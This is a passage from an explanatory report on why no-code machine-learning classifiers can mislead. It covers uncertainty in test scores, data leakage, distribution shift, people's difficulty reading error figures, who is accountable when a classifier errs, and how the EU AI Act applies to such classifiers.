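
Here p is the measured rate (0.9), n is the number of cases (50) and z is 1.96 for a 95 per cent interval. The interval runs from 79 to 96 per cent. Intervals calculated this way include the true rate in about 95 out of 100 such tests. The builder cannot tell from these 50 cases whether the classifier makes one mistake in five or one in 25.

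Sensitivity is usually less certain than accuracy, because it is calculated from only the positive cases. If 10 of the 50 people were ill and the classifier found 9 of them, the interval for its sensitivity runs from 60 to 98 per cent. The fracture model from 2026 probably found 10 of 13 fractures, which is consistent with a true sensitivity of 50 to 92 per cent.

Adding test cases makes an accuracy estimate more precise, but slowly. For an accuracy of 95 per cent, Baygin and colleagues give an interval of 84 to 99 per cent with 40 cases and 94 to 96 per cent with 4,000. Estimating that accuracy to within two percentage points takes 480 cases. On a platform that reserves a tenth of the data for testing, the builder would have to upload 4,800 examples to get that many.

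The calculation also assumes that the cases are independent, but several images of the same patient are not. Baygin and colleagues simulated 700 recordings from 10 people, with an accuracy of 86 per cent. Treating every recording as independent gave an interval of 83 to 88 per cent. Accounting for there being only 10 people widened it to between 68 and 92 per cent.

### Groups that an average hides

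Those 700 recordings also show how an average can hide poor results for some people. Three of the 10 people supplied many of the recordings, and the model did well on those. Its accuracy was 86 per cent across all the recordings, but 69 per cent when the researchers calculated it for each person and averaged the results. For three of the other seven people, the model was wrong more often than right.

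The same can happen with larger groups. A model that correctly classifies 93 per cent of 900 younger patients and 63 per cent of 100 older ones has an overall accuracy of 90 per cent. An older patient is more than five times as likely to get a wrong answer, but the builder will not see this unless somebody calculates the accuracy for each group separately.

Overall accuracy can also hide poor results on a category with few examples. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a textbook, describes an image classifier trained on 90 pictures of trucks and 400 of each other category. Its "truck" predictions were usually right, but it missed the great majority of trucks, mostly labeling them as cars. The overall accuracy did not reveal this.

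Even when a classifier has the same sensitivity and specificity for every group, a flagged patient's chance of having the disease depends on how common it is in their group. If 2 per cent of younger patients and 10 per cent of older ones have a disease, a classifier with 90 per cent sensitivity and specificity is right about 15.5 per cent of the younger patients it flags and 50 per cent of the older ones. A doctor who treats all flags alike will alarm many more healthy people for each case found among younger patients than among older ones.

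Checking each group separately is difficult when a group is small. If a disease has a prevalence of 2 per cent, a test set with 100 people from a minority group would contain about two who have it. That is too few to estimate sensitivity reliably, so the builder would have to deliberately collect more cases from that group. The data must also record which group each person belongs to.

### How people without training read the figures

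A confusion matrix contains most of what a builder needs to avoid these mistakes, but many people cannot read one. In *Designing Alternative Representations of Confusion Matrices to Support Non-Expert Public Understanding*, Shen, Jin and colleagues (2020) showed 102 people online a standard matrix summarising how well software had predicted which defendants in Florida would reoffend. Terms such as "false positive" gave 98 per cent of participants trouble, and 54 per cent did not know in which direction to read the table.

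The team then gave 483 people one of five versions and asked them 11 questions:

| Version | Average number of correct answers out of 11 |
|---|---|
| Standard table | 6.65 |
| Same table with plain labels, such as "labelled high risk" and "reoffended" | 8.18 |
| Flow chart with plain labels | 8.91 |

A tree diagram and a bar chart did no better overall than the table with plain labels. The plain labels mainly helped people find the right number and imagine how the software would treat a new defendant. They made no clear difference to the questions about comparisons and percentages, including one that the positive predictive value answers: what share of the people labelled high risk did not reoffend. The flow chart improved answers to the comparison and percentage questions, although people did not rate it as easier to understand.

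These participants were members of the public reading about somebody else's model, but people who know the subject and build their own models have trouble too. In *Visus*, Santos, Castelo and colleagues (2019) tested an AutoML tool with domain experts, including a biologist who studied plant genetics, using data from the experts' own fields. Users liked the tool, but some did not know what the scores meant or when to prefer one to another. The feedback is informal, and the paper does not report how many users had this difficulty.

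*Supporting End-User Understanding of Classification Errors* (Beauxis-Aussalet, van Doorn and Hardman, 2019) reports an experiment that tested 18 people on reading a score and, separately, on using it. Participants first had to find the threshold with the most false positives or false negatives. They then used the same data to choose a suitable threshold for tasks such as detecting cancer cells. Choosing a threshold took considerably more effort because they had to work out what a false positive would be in each situation. Non-experts who used tables made more mistakes than trained participants and were too sure of their answers. The experiment had only two people for each combination of background and chart, so its results justify little more than a larger study.

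*Risk expression using likelihood ratios and natural frequencies in Bayesian inference tasks*, a trial published in 2025, reports a similar pattern. In it, 329 medical and psychology students were asked for the positive predictive value of a test. Only 22 per cent answered correctly when given odds and likelihood ratios, which measure how much a result changes the odds of disease. Natural frequencies, which are plain counts of people like those in the table of 10,000, raised this to 36 per cent, but most students still answered incorrectly.

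Users can also pick up a model's error about how common something is. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025), 46 people without medical training decided whether invented patients had a cold, influenza or dengue fever. They received advice from two models, one of which was trained on data with far too many dengue cases. That model's advice doubled the odds that people would choose dengue over a cold, compared with the other model's advice. As the session went on, they also chose dengue more often before they saw the advice.

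When their first answer was wrong and the unbalanced model's was correct, the same people switched to the model's answer only 12 per cent of the time, compared with 55 per cent for the balanced model. A badly built classifier can therefore mislead its users and also make them reject its correct answers.

None of these experiments let participants ask a chat assistant about the scores. A current assistant can easily calculate the positive predictive value if the builder supplies the real prevalence, but a builder who thinks 90 per cent accuracy is enough to judge the classifier has no reason to ask.

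### Specialists make the same mistakes

Many doctors misread these figures too, even though interpreting test results is part of their job. *Boosting for insight and/or boosting for agency?* gives the example of a mammogram with a sensitivity of 90 per cent and a false positive rate of 9 per cent. If 1 per cent of the women tested have breast cancer, a woman with a positive result has about a 9 per cent chance of having it. *Illusion of knowledge in statistics among clinicians* cites research in which only 10 per cent of clinicians solved such problems when the information was in percentages. They often gave the sensitivity instead of the correct probability, which in this example would mean telling the woman that her chance was 90 per cent. *Natural frequency tree- versus conditional probability formula-based training* warns that such overestimates can cause patients considerable distress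 and lead to unnecessary care.

People who know the subject well can still misread a classifier's score. A doctor who builds a classifier may recognise a mislabelled scan but misunderstand what it means when the finished model flags one.

People who work with machine learning also have gaps in their knowledge of these measures. *Interactive Classification Metrics* (2024) observes that even experienced modellers can overlook the limits of common measures and often report only one. Beauxis-Aussalet and colleagues tested six machine learning practitioners. One, a self-taught developer whose job included testing classifiers, could not recall the formula for accuracy. Two others did not know one of the standard charts because their daily work did not involve it.

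Specialists also disagree about which measures to use. Some advise against the AUC when positive cases are rare, because a model can have a high AUC while most of its flags are wrong. They prefer measures based on precision. Van Calster and colleagues reply that the AUC measures only how well a model ranks cases, which it does properly at any prevalence, and that precision-based summaries leave out the people whom the model correctly clears. The two sides want to measure different things. A clinic cannot learn from either summary how many of its flags will be right. For that, it needs a confusion matrix for its own patients at its own threshold.

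Training seems to help. In the experiment by Beauxis-Aussalet and colleagues, the machine learning practitioners and mathematicians made almost no mistakes on the two-category tasks, whichever chart they used. But knowing how to read the other measures does not ensure that anybody reports them. The developer who had forgotten the formula for accuracy said, "Clients only ask for accuracy".

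## Why a good test score can fail in real use

A builder can read every figure on the results page correctly and still misjudge how well the model will work in real use, because the figures describe only the test cases. They are a good guide to real use if the model was not trained on the test cases, nobody used those cases to choose the model, and the cases that come later resemble them. When one of these conditions fails, the figures often look just as good, or better.

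### A model that recognises patients

Suppose a builder has ten photographs of each of 100 patients, half of whom are ill. The platform treats every photograph as a separate case and randomly puts 80 per cent of them in the training set. For any test photograph, about seven of the patient's other nine photographs will be in the training set, and the chance that none will be is less than one in two million.

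As with the odd and even case numbers in Bern, a model could reach almost 100 per cent accuracy on this test just by matching each photograph to a patient in its training data, perhaps by a birthmark or the pattern of blood vessels, and repeating that patient's label. With a new patient it would have nothing to match, so it would be right about half the time.

The builder can prevent this by keeping each patient's ten photographs together, with 80 patients in the training set and the other 20 in the test set. The same model would then score about 50 per cent, and the builder would see that it was useless.

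This is data leakage. The model trains on information that it will not have in real use, which inflates its test score. Leakage can matter even with only two photographs per patient. For 80 per cent of the test photographs, the patient's other photograph would be in the training set. A model that recognised those patients and guessed the rest would score about 90 per cent.

*Code-Free Automated Machine-Learning (AutoML) Classification of Curated MRI Images*, published in October 2026, shows how this problem can arise on a no-code platform. A team from several American medical schools downloaded 2,000 brain scan images, each labelled with one of five rare diseases, from Kaggle, a website where people share data. Google's platform randomly assigned 1,588 images to training, 200 to validation and 200 to testing. Training took just under two hours, and the classifier labelled all 200 test images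 correctly.

Before uploading anything, the team had checked for leakage by computing a digital fingerprint of every file. It found 12 duplicates, several of them spread across the training, validation and test folders that came with the data. It removed the duplicates and let the platform make a new split. But fingerprints match only when two files are identical, so the check could not find neighbouring slices of the same brain. The data had no patient identifiers, and the public documentation does not give the number of patients, so the 200 test images could have come from 200 people or far fewer.

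*Code-Free Automated Machine-Learning (AutoML) Classification of Curated MRI Images* therefore warns against taking the perfect score as evidence that the classifier can diagnose patients. Leakage is only one of its reasons. The collection contained only the 400 images in each category with the best contrast, sharpness and brightness, while hospital scans vary more in quality. Every test image showed one of the five diseases, so the classifier never had to recognise a healthy brain. The team could not check the labels against medical records. Another group's custom-built network also scored almost perfectly on the same collection, which suggests that the scores were high because the images were easy to classify, not because of the no-code tool.

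Splitting a dataset by image can inflate a model's test score. *More slices, less truth* (2022) reports that published models usually have an accuracy above 95 per cent when the test set is a random selection of images, but 60 to 90 per cent when the test images come from patients who were not in the training set. The models did different tasks, so leakage may not explain the whole gap.

*Using a ResNet-18 Network to Detect Features of Alzheimer's Disease* (2022) reports a failed attempt to reproduce accuracies close to 100 per cent on brain scans. The scores rose significantly when the team divided the data by slice instead of by person. Even then the median accuracy was only 84 per cent, so leakage may explain only part of the original result.

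Researchers don't always use identifiers, even when they are available. *MalariaNet* (2026) discusses a popular collection of 27,558 blood cell images from about 200 patients' slides. Every file name includes the slide's identifier, yet researchers usually divide the collection at random by cell, as the first version of the *MalariaNet* study did.

### How widespread leakage is

Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, distinguish eight types of leakage. All of them could occur in the clinic manager's file of missed appointments:

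| Type of leakage | What it might look like at the clinic |
|---|---|
| No test set | The manager scores the model on the appointments it learned from |
| Processing before the split | Blank distances are replaced with an average that includes the test appointments |
| Choosing columns before the split | The manager keeps the columns that best match no-shows in the whole file |
| Duplicates | The booking system exported some appointments twice |
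| A column that gives away the answer | Staff fill in "reason for absence" after the appointment |
| Wrong order in time | The model learns from June's appointments and the test uses March's |
| Related cases | One patient's visits are in both the training set and the test set |
| Unrepresentative test set | The test covers city sites, but the clinic will use the model at a rural one |

Software that controls the whole process can prevent most of the errors in the top half of the table, as long as the builder uploads raw data. Preventing the others requires knowing where the data came from. Kapoor and Narayanan describe a model that predicted high blood pressure partly from whether patients were taking drugs for it. A doctor would probably notice this sooner than a programmer would.

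To find out how common leakage is, Kapoor and Narayanan collected 22 papers that documented errors in particular fields. All 22 reported leakage, which affected a total of 294 papers in 17 fields. The researchers' running list on Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* had 648 papers in 30 fields at its latest update, in May 2024. They suggest in AI Snake Oil's *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle* that this is a vast underestimate, because most of the reviews they relied on examined only the text of papers, and some errors are visible only in the code.

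The total does not give the overall share of papers with errors, because the list covers only fields where somebody looked for them. The share also varies widely among those fields. A review in law found problems in 156 of 171 papers, and one in brain imaging found them in 18 of 122.

Kapoor and Narayanan also corrected leakage in several papers from leading political science journals. The papers had reported that complex machine learning models predicted civil wars far better than logistic regression. One team had filled in missing values for the training and test data together, and another had used columns that stood in for the outcome. With the errors corrected, the complex models did not do substantially better than logistic regression. Kapoor and Narayanan note that nobody could have found these errors just by reading the papers.

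### The best of many models

A score can be too high even without leakage. If software tests 100 models on the same 100 validation cases, and each model is right 80 per cent of the time, some will score above 80 per cent by chance and others below. If their mistakes are unrelated, the best of the 100 will typically score about 89 per cent. With only ten models, the best would score about 86 per cent. In either case, the winner will still be right 80 per cent of the time on new cases. The models on a real platform tend to make many of the same mistakes, which makes the effect smaller.

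A separate test set solves this problem as long as nobody uses it to choose between models. A builder can easily break that rule without noticing. Suppose the clinic manager trains 20 versions of a classifier on Google's platform, checking the test score and changing a setting after each one, then publishes the version with the highest score. The platform would score all 20 versions on the same test rows, so the manager has used the test set to choose a model, and the winning score is probably too high.

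Selection can also leave the builder with a worse model than one found earlier in the search. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (Schneider, Bischl and Feurer, 2025) reanalysed the records of automated searches from seven large studies. In more than a third of the searches, tuning brought hardly any improvement over the starting point. In about 60 per cent of the rest, the final choice did at least as well on new data as any model that had been in the lead earlier. In about 10 per cent of the rest, it did worse than the default or the first setting tried, so the builder would have done better not to search.

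The risk was highest for builders with few examples. Schneider and colleagues analysed 14,400 searches in more detail, each covering 500 settings. The odds that a search ended with a worse model than one it had ranked first earlier were about 47 per cent lower with 5,000 examples than with 500. Repeating five-fold cross-validation five times, instead of using a single validation set, lowered the odds by about 38 per cent. With 500 examples and a single validation set, the study's estimates imply that the chosen model's validation accuracy was about three percentage points too high for a simple linear method and five for CatBoost, a more flexible method based on decision trees.

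Leakage can cause errors much larger than three to five points. Schneider and colleagues also cite a large study of Kaggle's prediction contests, which found little evidence of serious overfitting even though contestants had repeatedly tested their models on the same public data. Selection is a minor problem for a builder with thousands of examples and an untouched test set, but a builder with a few hundred examples should expect the published classifier to do somewhat worse than its validation score.

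### When the real cases are different

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was built on and the data it is used on. It was one likely reason the skin model built by Faes and colleagues did so badly on a different collection of images. The cause can be hard to identify, as a Toronto hospital found when it tested a model for babies with swollen kidneys.

*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that used ultrasound images to predict which babies would need surgery for a kidney blockage. The model had an AUC of 0.90 on a random fifth of the original data. On images collected from new patients between August and December 2020, it flagged every kidney as blocked, and its AUC was 0.50, no better than guessing.

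The original images were JPEG files, while the new ones were PNGs. When the team saved the processed new images as JPEGs and read them in again, the AUC rose to 0.85. The team also suspected differences between the patients, because the new ones were younger and a larger share of their blocked kidneys were on the right. But giving the model each patient's age and the side of the kidney raised the AUC only to 0.51. A clinic could cause the same failure without realizing it if a software update changed the format of its exported scans.

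Patients and treatment also differ between places. *Putting the I in AML* (2026), a review of AI for acute myeloid leukaemia, describes a survival model trained in Toulouse that had an AUC of only 0.55 for patients in Bordeaux who received the drug azacitidine. The drop is usually smaller; *Artificial intelligence models for predicting acute kidney injury* (2025) found that AUCs often fell by 0.05 to 0.1 on outside data.

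A model can also become outdated in the place where it was built. If the clinic starts sending text reminders, forgetful patients may begin to turn up, and a classifier trained on last year's records will flag too many of them. *Identifying and evaluating barriers for the implementation of machine learning* (2022) measured the effect of such drift on intensive care models. The AUC of a kidney injury model fell from 0.86 to 0.70, while models that predicted whether patients would return to intensive care lost no more than 0.03. Builders therefore can't assume that different models will lose about the same amount.

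Shortcuts make a model especially sensitive to these changes. Suppose a hospital's doctors place a ruler beside 90 per cent of the dangerous moles they photograph and 10 per cent of the harmless ones. A classifier that relied only on the ruler would be right 90 per cent of the time. Splitting the data by patient would not reveal the problem, because the test patients' photographs would follow the same pattern. In a family doctor's surgery, where nobody uses a ruler, the classifier would label every mole harmless.

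*More slices, less truth* found signs of something similar in heat maps of the heart scans its models got most badly wrong. The areas that contributed most to the decision were always around the heart rather than in it. The rare-disease scans from Kaggle could have differed between diseases in their borders, orientation or contrast, but the study did not check for this.

### What proper validation involves

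Validation starts with splitting the data into training and test sets, and the right split depends on how the classifier will be used. If it will be used on new patients, the builder should keep all of each patient's data in the same set. If it will be used at a new site, the builder should hold back at least one whole site for testing. If it will predict next year's cases, the builder should hold back the newest cases. The clinic manager may want all three, in which case the test set should contain recent appointments from a site and patients that are not in the training data.

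The next step is external validation on data that somebody else collected, preferably at more than one place. The builder should finalize the model and its threshold before this test. Adjusting them after seeing the results turns the outside data into another validation set, and the builder then needs fresh data for an unbiased score. The Toronto team correctly used fresh data after it found the problem with the image format. It retrained the model on the old and new images together, then tested it on another set of new patients, where the AUC was 0.91.

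Stored data can't show whether the system will work in daily use, when half the fields in a record may still be blank. To test this, a hospital can run a silent trial, as in the Toronto test, in which the model makes predictions about current patients but the staff treating them do not see the results. *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities* (2026) lists what such a trial can measure besides accuracy, including missing data, delays and the number of alerts. The clinic manager could run one cheaply by saving each week's predictions in a file that the receptionists cannot open, then comparing them with who turned up.

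A silent trial cannot show whether the predictions help, because nobody acts on them. Testing that requires another trial in which staff see the predictions, preferably with a comparison group that works without them.

Somebody has to keep checking the model once it is in use, but acting on its predictions makes this harder. Suppose the classifier flags 100 patients, 60 of whom would have missed their appointments. The receptionists phone all 100, and 40 of those 60 now come. The records show 20 no-shows, so only 20 per cent of the flags appear to have been right, instead of 60 per cent. A manager might conclude that the classifier had got worse, when the phone calls had worked. If the clinic retrains on these records, the new model may predict that the patients the old one flagged will attend. One remedy is to leave a small random group of flagged patients without a call. This is easy to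 justify when the patients would miss only a reminder, but not when they would miss follow-up for a suspected cancer.

### How often anyone does this

*Methodological Approaches to and Reported Performance of Applications of Automated Machine Learning* (Castonguay, Hegg-Deloye and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 13 studies of type 2 diabetes published between 2017 and 2025. Only a few included tests on outside or newly collected data, and performance sometimes declined in those tests. AUCs ranged from 0.74 to 0.99, and very high AUCs were more common in studies with a higher risk of bias. None of the studies shared its full code.

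The review contains less evidence about AutoML than its title suggests, because only two of the 13 studies used a fully automated process and ten relied mainly on manual methods. Some of the 13 studies predicted something other than who would develop diabetes, such as who would take part in a prevention programme, so their scores are not comparable.

Reviews of other medical models found a similar shortage of outside tests:

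- In *Performance of diabetes risk prediction models* (2025), 22 per cent of the models had an external validation. All of these used traditional regression methods.
- In *Smart Devices and Multimodal Systems for Mental Health Monitoring* (2026), 3 of 44 studies that proposed a classifier had tested it on independent data.
- In the 2025 review of kidney injury models, about a third of the studies had an external validation.
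- In *Deep Learning for the Assessment of Alveolar Bone Loss on Intraoral Radiographs* (2026), a review of dental X-ray studies, two studies had one. Only 4 of the 16 publications confirmed that they had split the data by patient.

Silent trials are rarer still. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 published between 2015 and 2025. Most reported measures such as the AUC, but far fewer described checking the model's output against the patients' actual conditions. The review found no formal guidelines for running these trials. Melissa McCradden, one of the researchers, wants silent trials to be mandatory before hospitals adopt AI tools, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026).

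There is even less evidence about what happens after deployment. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (2026) found many papers recommending that hospitals name someone responsible for each model and plan for its retirement, but little direct evidence of how organisations monitor or withdraw models in practice.

### Whether no-code tools make this worse

Specialists make these mistakes too, which weakens the case for blaming no-code tools. Researchers wrote the 648 papers on the Princeton list, and most of them presumably wrote their own code. Narayanan admits to several such failures in earlier work and expects more.

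Commercial developers have had failures too. Kwong and colleagues cite the Epic Sepsis Model, which a large supplier of medical records software offered to hospitals to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hospitals had adopted it widely before an external validation in 2021 found that it ranked patients poorly and gave unreliable probabilities. Official approval does not mean that anyone has tested a product on new patients. HealthDay reports that researchers looked at 1,357 AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared by December 2025 and could link only 2.5 per cent to a registered prospective trial. Three studies had measured outcomes such as deaths or readmissions.

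These failures show that expertise is not enough, though it may still make a difference. Many scientists who use machine learning know their own subject well but, like non-experts who use no-code tools, have little training in testing models. Kapoor partly blames courses that present machine learning as something researchers can learn in a few hours, according to an article reposted by Machine Learning Times.

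A good platform may even prevent some errors. In the diabetes review, studies with more automated methods tended to have a lower risk of bias in how they chose their columns, though not necessarily in the rest of the analysis. This fits the table of leakage types, where software can handle the order of the steps but not the facts behind the data. None of these reviews compares how often leakage occurs in no-code and hand-coded models, so we can't tell from them which kind has more mistakes per model.

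The number of models is a stronger reason for concern. Suppose a hospital's specialists build four classifiers a year and one has a serious flaw. If a no-code tool lets 50 other employees build two each, with the same error rate, the hospital will have 25 more flawed classifiers. It will also have more useful ones, but it has to find out which are which, and proper validation takes far longer than the afternoon spent building a model.

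These classifiers are also likely to get less scrutiny. Kapoor says that peer reviewers do not have time to examine models closely, but other researchers can still check a published paper, which is how the errors on the Princeton list came to light. A classifier that a manager builds for one clinic may never be checked by anyone else.

An AI agent can do part of that job. It can point out a column that almost perfectly predicts the answer, and it could have searched the rare-disease scans for nearly identical images, a check the team did not do. But it could not have reliably identified which images came from the same patient, because the collection did not include that information.

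### Whether a no-code classifier has harmed anyone

The studies of no-code tools contain no documented case of a classifier harming a particular person. This is only weak evidence that the tools are safe, because most of the studies tested models on stored data and never used them to make decisions about patients. Harm would also be hard to trace, since a patient who never received a follow-up scan would be unlikely to know that a classifier was the reason, let alone how it was built.

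The nearest documented case involves models that reached patients without being built on reliable data. In *Evidence of unreliable data and poor data provenance*, Gibson, White and colleagues (2026) investigated two popular Kaggle datasets, one on stroke and one on diabetes. Neither came with information on when, where, why or how the data were collected, and the team could not establish that the datasets were authentic. The team found 125 studies that had used them to build prediction models. There was evidence that three of the models had been used in clinical practice, and a medical device patent cited another.

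According to The Medical Republic's *AI stroke, diabetes tools built on dodgy datasets*, developers had turned another 11 models into tools for computers or phones, including two stroke risk calculators that the public could still use. QUT (2026), the Australian university where Gibson works, said in July that journals had retracted seven of the articles.

Gibson and colleagues document a risk to patients but no injuries, and they do not report that anyone built these models without code. But the case matters for no-code builders, who can download a file from Kaggle as easily as a researcher can and may take its popularity as a sign of quality, as trained people have done. Retraction Watch's *Kaggle removes problematic stroke dataset for copyright infringement* (2026) describes a preprint that justified using the stroke data by saying that more than 100 research articles had used it. The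 preprint took that figure from the research that had exposed the data as unreliable. If the records do not describe real patients, a classifier can pass every test on them, however carefully the data are split, and its score will not measure how well it would classify real patients.

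## Who answers when a classifier is wrong

Suppose the clinic's classifier flags a patient as a likely no-show, and the receptionist double-books the slot. The patient arrives on time and has to wait an hour because of a mistake to which the vendor, the manager who built the classifier and the clinic that acted on its prediction all contributed.

| Party | What they know | What they control | What the mistake costs them |
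|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor | How the software works, but little about the clinic | The defaults, the warnings and the steps before publishing | Usually nothing |
| Builder (the manager) | Where the data came from and what the classifier is for | The labels, the columns, the threshold and the decision to publish | Perhaps an awkward conversation |
| Organisation (the clinic) | What staff do with flagged patients | Whether to double-book, phone or do nothing | A complaint, if the patient makes one |
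| Person classified (the patient) | Whether they meant to come | Almost nothing | An hour, or far more if the classifier screens for cancer |

Only the patient could have known that this prediction was wrong, and the patient probably does not know that anybody made a prediction.

This division affects the classifier itself, because the builder chooses a threshold by comparing the costs of two kinds of error. Suppose an empty slot costs the clinic €50. When both double-booked patients turn up, the clinic pays €5 in overtime and the patients lose €45 worth of time. A manager who counts only the clinic's costs should double-book anyone with more than a 9 per cent chance of staying away (5 / 55). Including the patients' time raises that threshold to 50 per cent (50 / 100). Both calculations are correct, and the results page would not show the manager whose costs to include.

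### Why each party expects another to check

Real chains are often longer than the clinic's. Somebody collected the photographs used to train a pre-trained network, and somebody else may have uploaded the builder's data to Kaggle. In *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (2023), Cobbe, Veale and Singh argue that several organisations, linked by flows of data, jointly produce such a system's results. Each can see only a few steps along the chain, a limit they call the "accountability horizon". The clinic manager knows which vendor supplied the platform but not who labelled the images used to train its network. The vendor knows that a customer uploaded a spreadsheet but may not know that receptionists now double-book patients because of it.

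Besides having limited knowledge, people disagree about whose job it is to look for problems. Widder and Nafus interviewed 27 AI engineers in companies, universities and open-source projects for *Dislocated accountabilities in the "AI supply chain"* (2023). Under responsible AI guidelines, these engineers were supposed to consider how their systems might cause harm. Many thought this was outside their power, skills or responsibility, and often assumed it was the job of whoever came before or after them in the chain.

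An engineer who writes a general module has some reason to think this, since the module may end up in a thousand products. A clinic manager has much less reason, because the manager knows what the model will be used for and nobody later in the chain will test it. But a manager who bought a finished-looking product from a large company could easily assume that the company had already checked it.

Lewicki, Lee and colleagues explain in *Out of Context* (2023) why the company could not have ensured fairness on its own. They studied AI that companies sell as a ready-to-use service, and argue that its fairness depends on where and how people use it, while the vendor sells much the same service to everyone. They sort these services by how much freedom the customer has. A customer who trains a model has more control over its fairness than one who rents a finished model, but can also make more mistakes.

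Checking fairness takes skill too. Caton and Haas, in their survey *Fairness in Machine Learning*, describe a skills gap. Researchers have produced so many ways to measure and correct unfairness that the field has become harder for outsiders to use. The measures also conflict, so a "make it fair" button would not solve the problem. If a disease is more common among older patients, a classifier with the same sensitivity and specificity for every age group is equal by one measure, but its flags are right more often for older patients, so it is unequal by another. Somebody has to decide which inequality matters more for the decision at hand. The startups that Hopkins and Booth interviewed had found no effective way even to check for unfairness.

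### The dispute over Amazon's face-matching service

A public dispute in 2018 over Rekognition, an Amazon service that compares faces, was about this division of responsibility. Customers did not train the model, but they supplied the photographs and could change the threshold for a match. The dispute therefore shows what happens when a customer leaves a single default unchanged, but it is not evidence about the quality of models that customers build.

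The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights group, used Amazon's facial recognition service to compare photographs of every member of Congress with 25,000 public arrest photographs. The group kept the default threshold of 80 per cent, according to *Amazon's facial recognition tool misidentified 28 members of Congress in ACLU test* (Suppe, 2018). The ACLU's *Amazon’s Face Recognition Falsely Matched 28 Members of Congress With Mugshots* reports that the software matched 28 members with other people's arrest photographs at that setting. The test cost $12.33, Courthouse News reported.

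About one in 19 of the 535 members of Congress had a false match. The software made some 13.4 million comparisons (535 × 25,000), so it wrongly matched one member for every 480,000 or so comparisons. The error rate per person was much higher than the rate per comparison because each search gave the software 25,000 chances to be wrong.

The errors also fell disproportionately on people of colour, who made up 20 per cent of Congress but 39 per cent of the false matches, Connecticut Public (2018) reported. About one in ten members of colour were falsely matched, compared with about one in 25 of the others.

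Amazon replied that the ACLU should have changed the setting. A spokeswoman said that a threshold of 80 per cent was acceptable for photographs of "hot dogs, chairs, animals", but not for identifying people with reasonable certainty. The company recommended 95 per cent, according to Courthouse News.

The ACLU answered that Amazon had chosen the setting it was now criticising. The ACLU of Northern California said Amazon gave all customers the same default and made no effort to ask what they were using the service for. The ACLU also pointed to a page on Amazon's website that showed 80 per cent for "Face-Based User Verification".

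That page is weaker evidence than it looks. Verification normally means comparing a person with one stored photograph, for example to let an employee log in. At the error rate in the ACLU's test, a single comparison would rarely produce a false match, but a search through 25,000 arrest photographs often would. A threshold that is reasonable for employee logins can therefore be dangerous for a police search. This supports Amazon's claim that the right setting depends on the use, but it also supports the ACLU's complaint, because a company that knows this and sells to police forces has good reason to ask customers how they plan to use the system.

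In *Amazon Facial Surveillance Technology Falsely Identifies 28 Members of Congress with Mugshots*, the ACLU of Northern California wrote that its test method mirrored how a sheriff's department in Oregon used the service. Amazon recommended a confidence threshold of 95 per cent, but the software also worked at 80, so the recommendation could protect someone searched in this way only if the officers had read and followed it.

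A higher threshold makes the software miss more genuine matches. The ACLU's test counted only false matches, so it can't show which setting police should have used. The ACLU also argued that changing the threshold would not remove the danger of face surveillance and might make it worse, presumably because police could then track people more reliably. Whatever the threshold, somebody has to decide whether police should run the search at all, and they can't make that decision from a vendor's default or a builder's test score.

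### When a builder becomes a "provider" in EU law

The European Union's AI Act assigns duties to people and organisations according to their roles. Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* reproduces the definitions in force since July 2026. A "provider" develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. A "deployer" uses an AI system under its own authority.

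An organisation can be the provider of a classifier that it uses only internally, because "putting into service" includes supplying a system for one's own use. The Act makes no exception for people who build without writing code, though many organisations that use a no-code platform may think of themselves as customers and therefore deployers. The law firm Härting's *Provider or deployer* gives the example of a human resources department that has its own IT staff build a tool to sort job applications. The company is both provider and deployer, and this generally remains true if the tool runs on a language model that the company rents from someone else.

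How much this matters depends on whether the system is "high-risk". A system can be high-risk in two ways. It can be a product, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside assessment under EU product law, as many medical devices do. Or it can serve one of the sensitive uses that the Act lists in eight areas, such as employment, education and law enforcement. The same few clicks can therefore have very different consequences:

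| What someone does with a no-code platform | Likely position under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| A golfer predicts when to play | Personal use, with no practical duties |
| A university compares models on stored scans and never uses them on patients | Exempt as research |
| A clinic predicts no-shows and sends reminders | Provider and deployer, probably not high-risk |
| A firm sorts job applicants | Provider and deployer of a high-risk system |
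| A company sells a classifier that diagnoses skin cancer | Provider of a high-risk system |
| A hospital builds the same classifier for its own patients | Provider, but possibly not high-risk |

The provider of a high-risk system has to manage its risks, use training and test data that meet quality criteria, keep logs, arrange human oversight and write instructions for use, among other things. It generally also has to register the system in an EU database. Registration would help regulators learn which classifiers exist so that they can oversee them, but only for high-risk systems. In its answers to common questions, the European Commission repeats an estimate from the time of the original proposal that 85 per cent of AI systems would have no requirements to meet.

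The clinic's classifier probably belongs to that majority as long as it only prompts reminders. If a public clinic used it to refuse people appointments, it would come closer to one of the sensitive areas, access to essential public services. Its legal position could change even if the threshold and the data stayed the same, because the Act's requirements depend on what the system is for.

None of the duties for high-risk systems apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect six days earlier, postponed them. The rules for the listed sensitive uses now begin on 2 December 2027, and those for products on 2 August 2028. The official reasons include delays in writing technical standards and in setting up national authorities.

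The same regulation exempts older systems from the high-risk requirements unless their design changes significantly. A firm that starts using a classifier for job applicants in November 2027 could keep it for years without meeting those requirements, while a competitor that starts a month later could not. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A no-code builder's exemption will depend largely on whether retraining counts as a significant change in design. A builder who uploads another year's records and clicks "train" may get a different kind of model without asking for one.

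Small organisations will be able to use a simplified form for the technical documentation. All small and medium-sized companies will be able to set up a quality management system in a simpler way, an option previously limited to the very smallest. The regulation still requires their systems to provide the same level of protection.

### What the vendor still owes

A customer can also become a provider by changing what an existing system is for. Suppose a recruiter pastes 200 CVs into a general chat assistant and has it sort them into "interview" and "reject". Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, which gives the amended text, an organisation that makes a system high-risk in this way takes over the provider's duties. The company that first sold the assistant is no longer the provider of that system.

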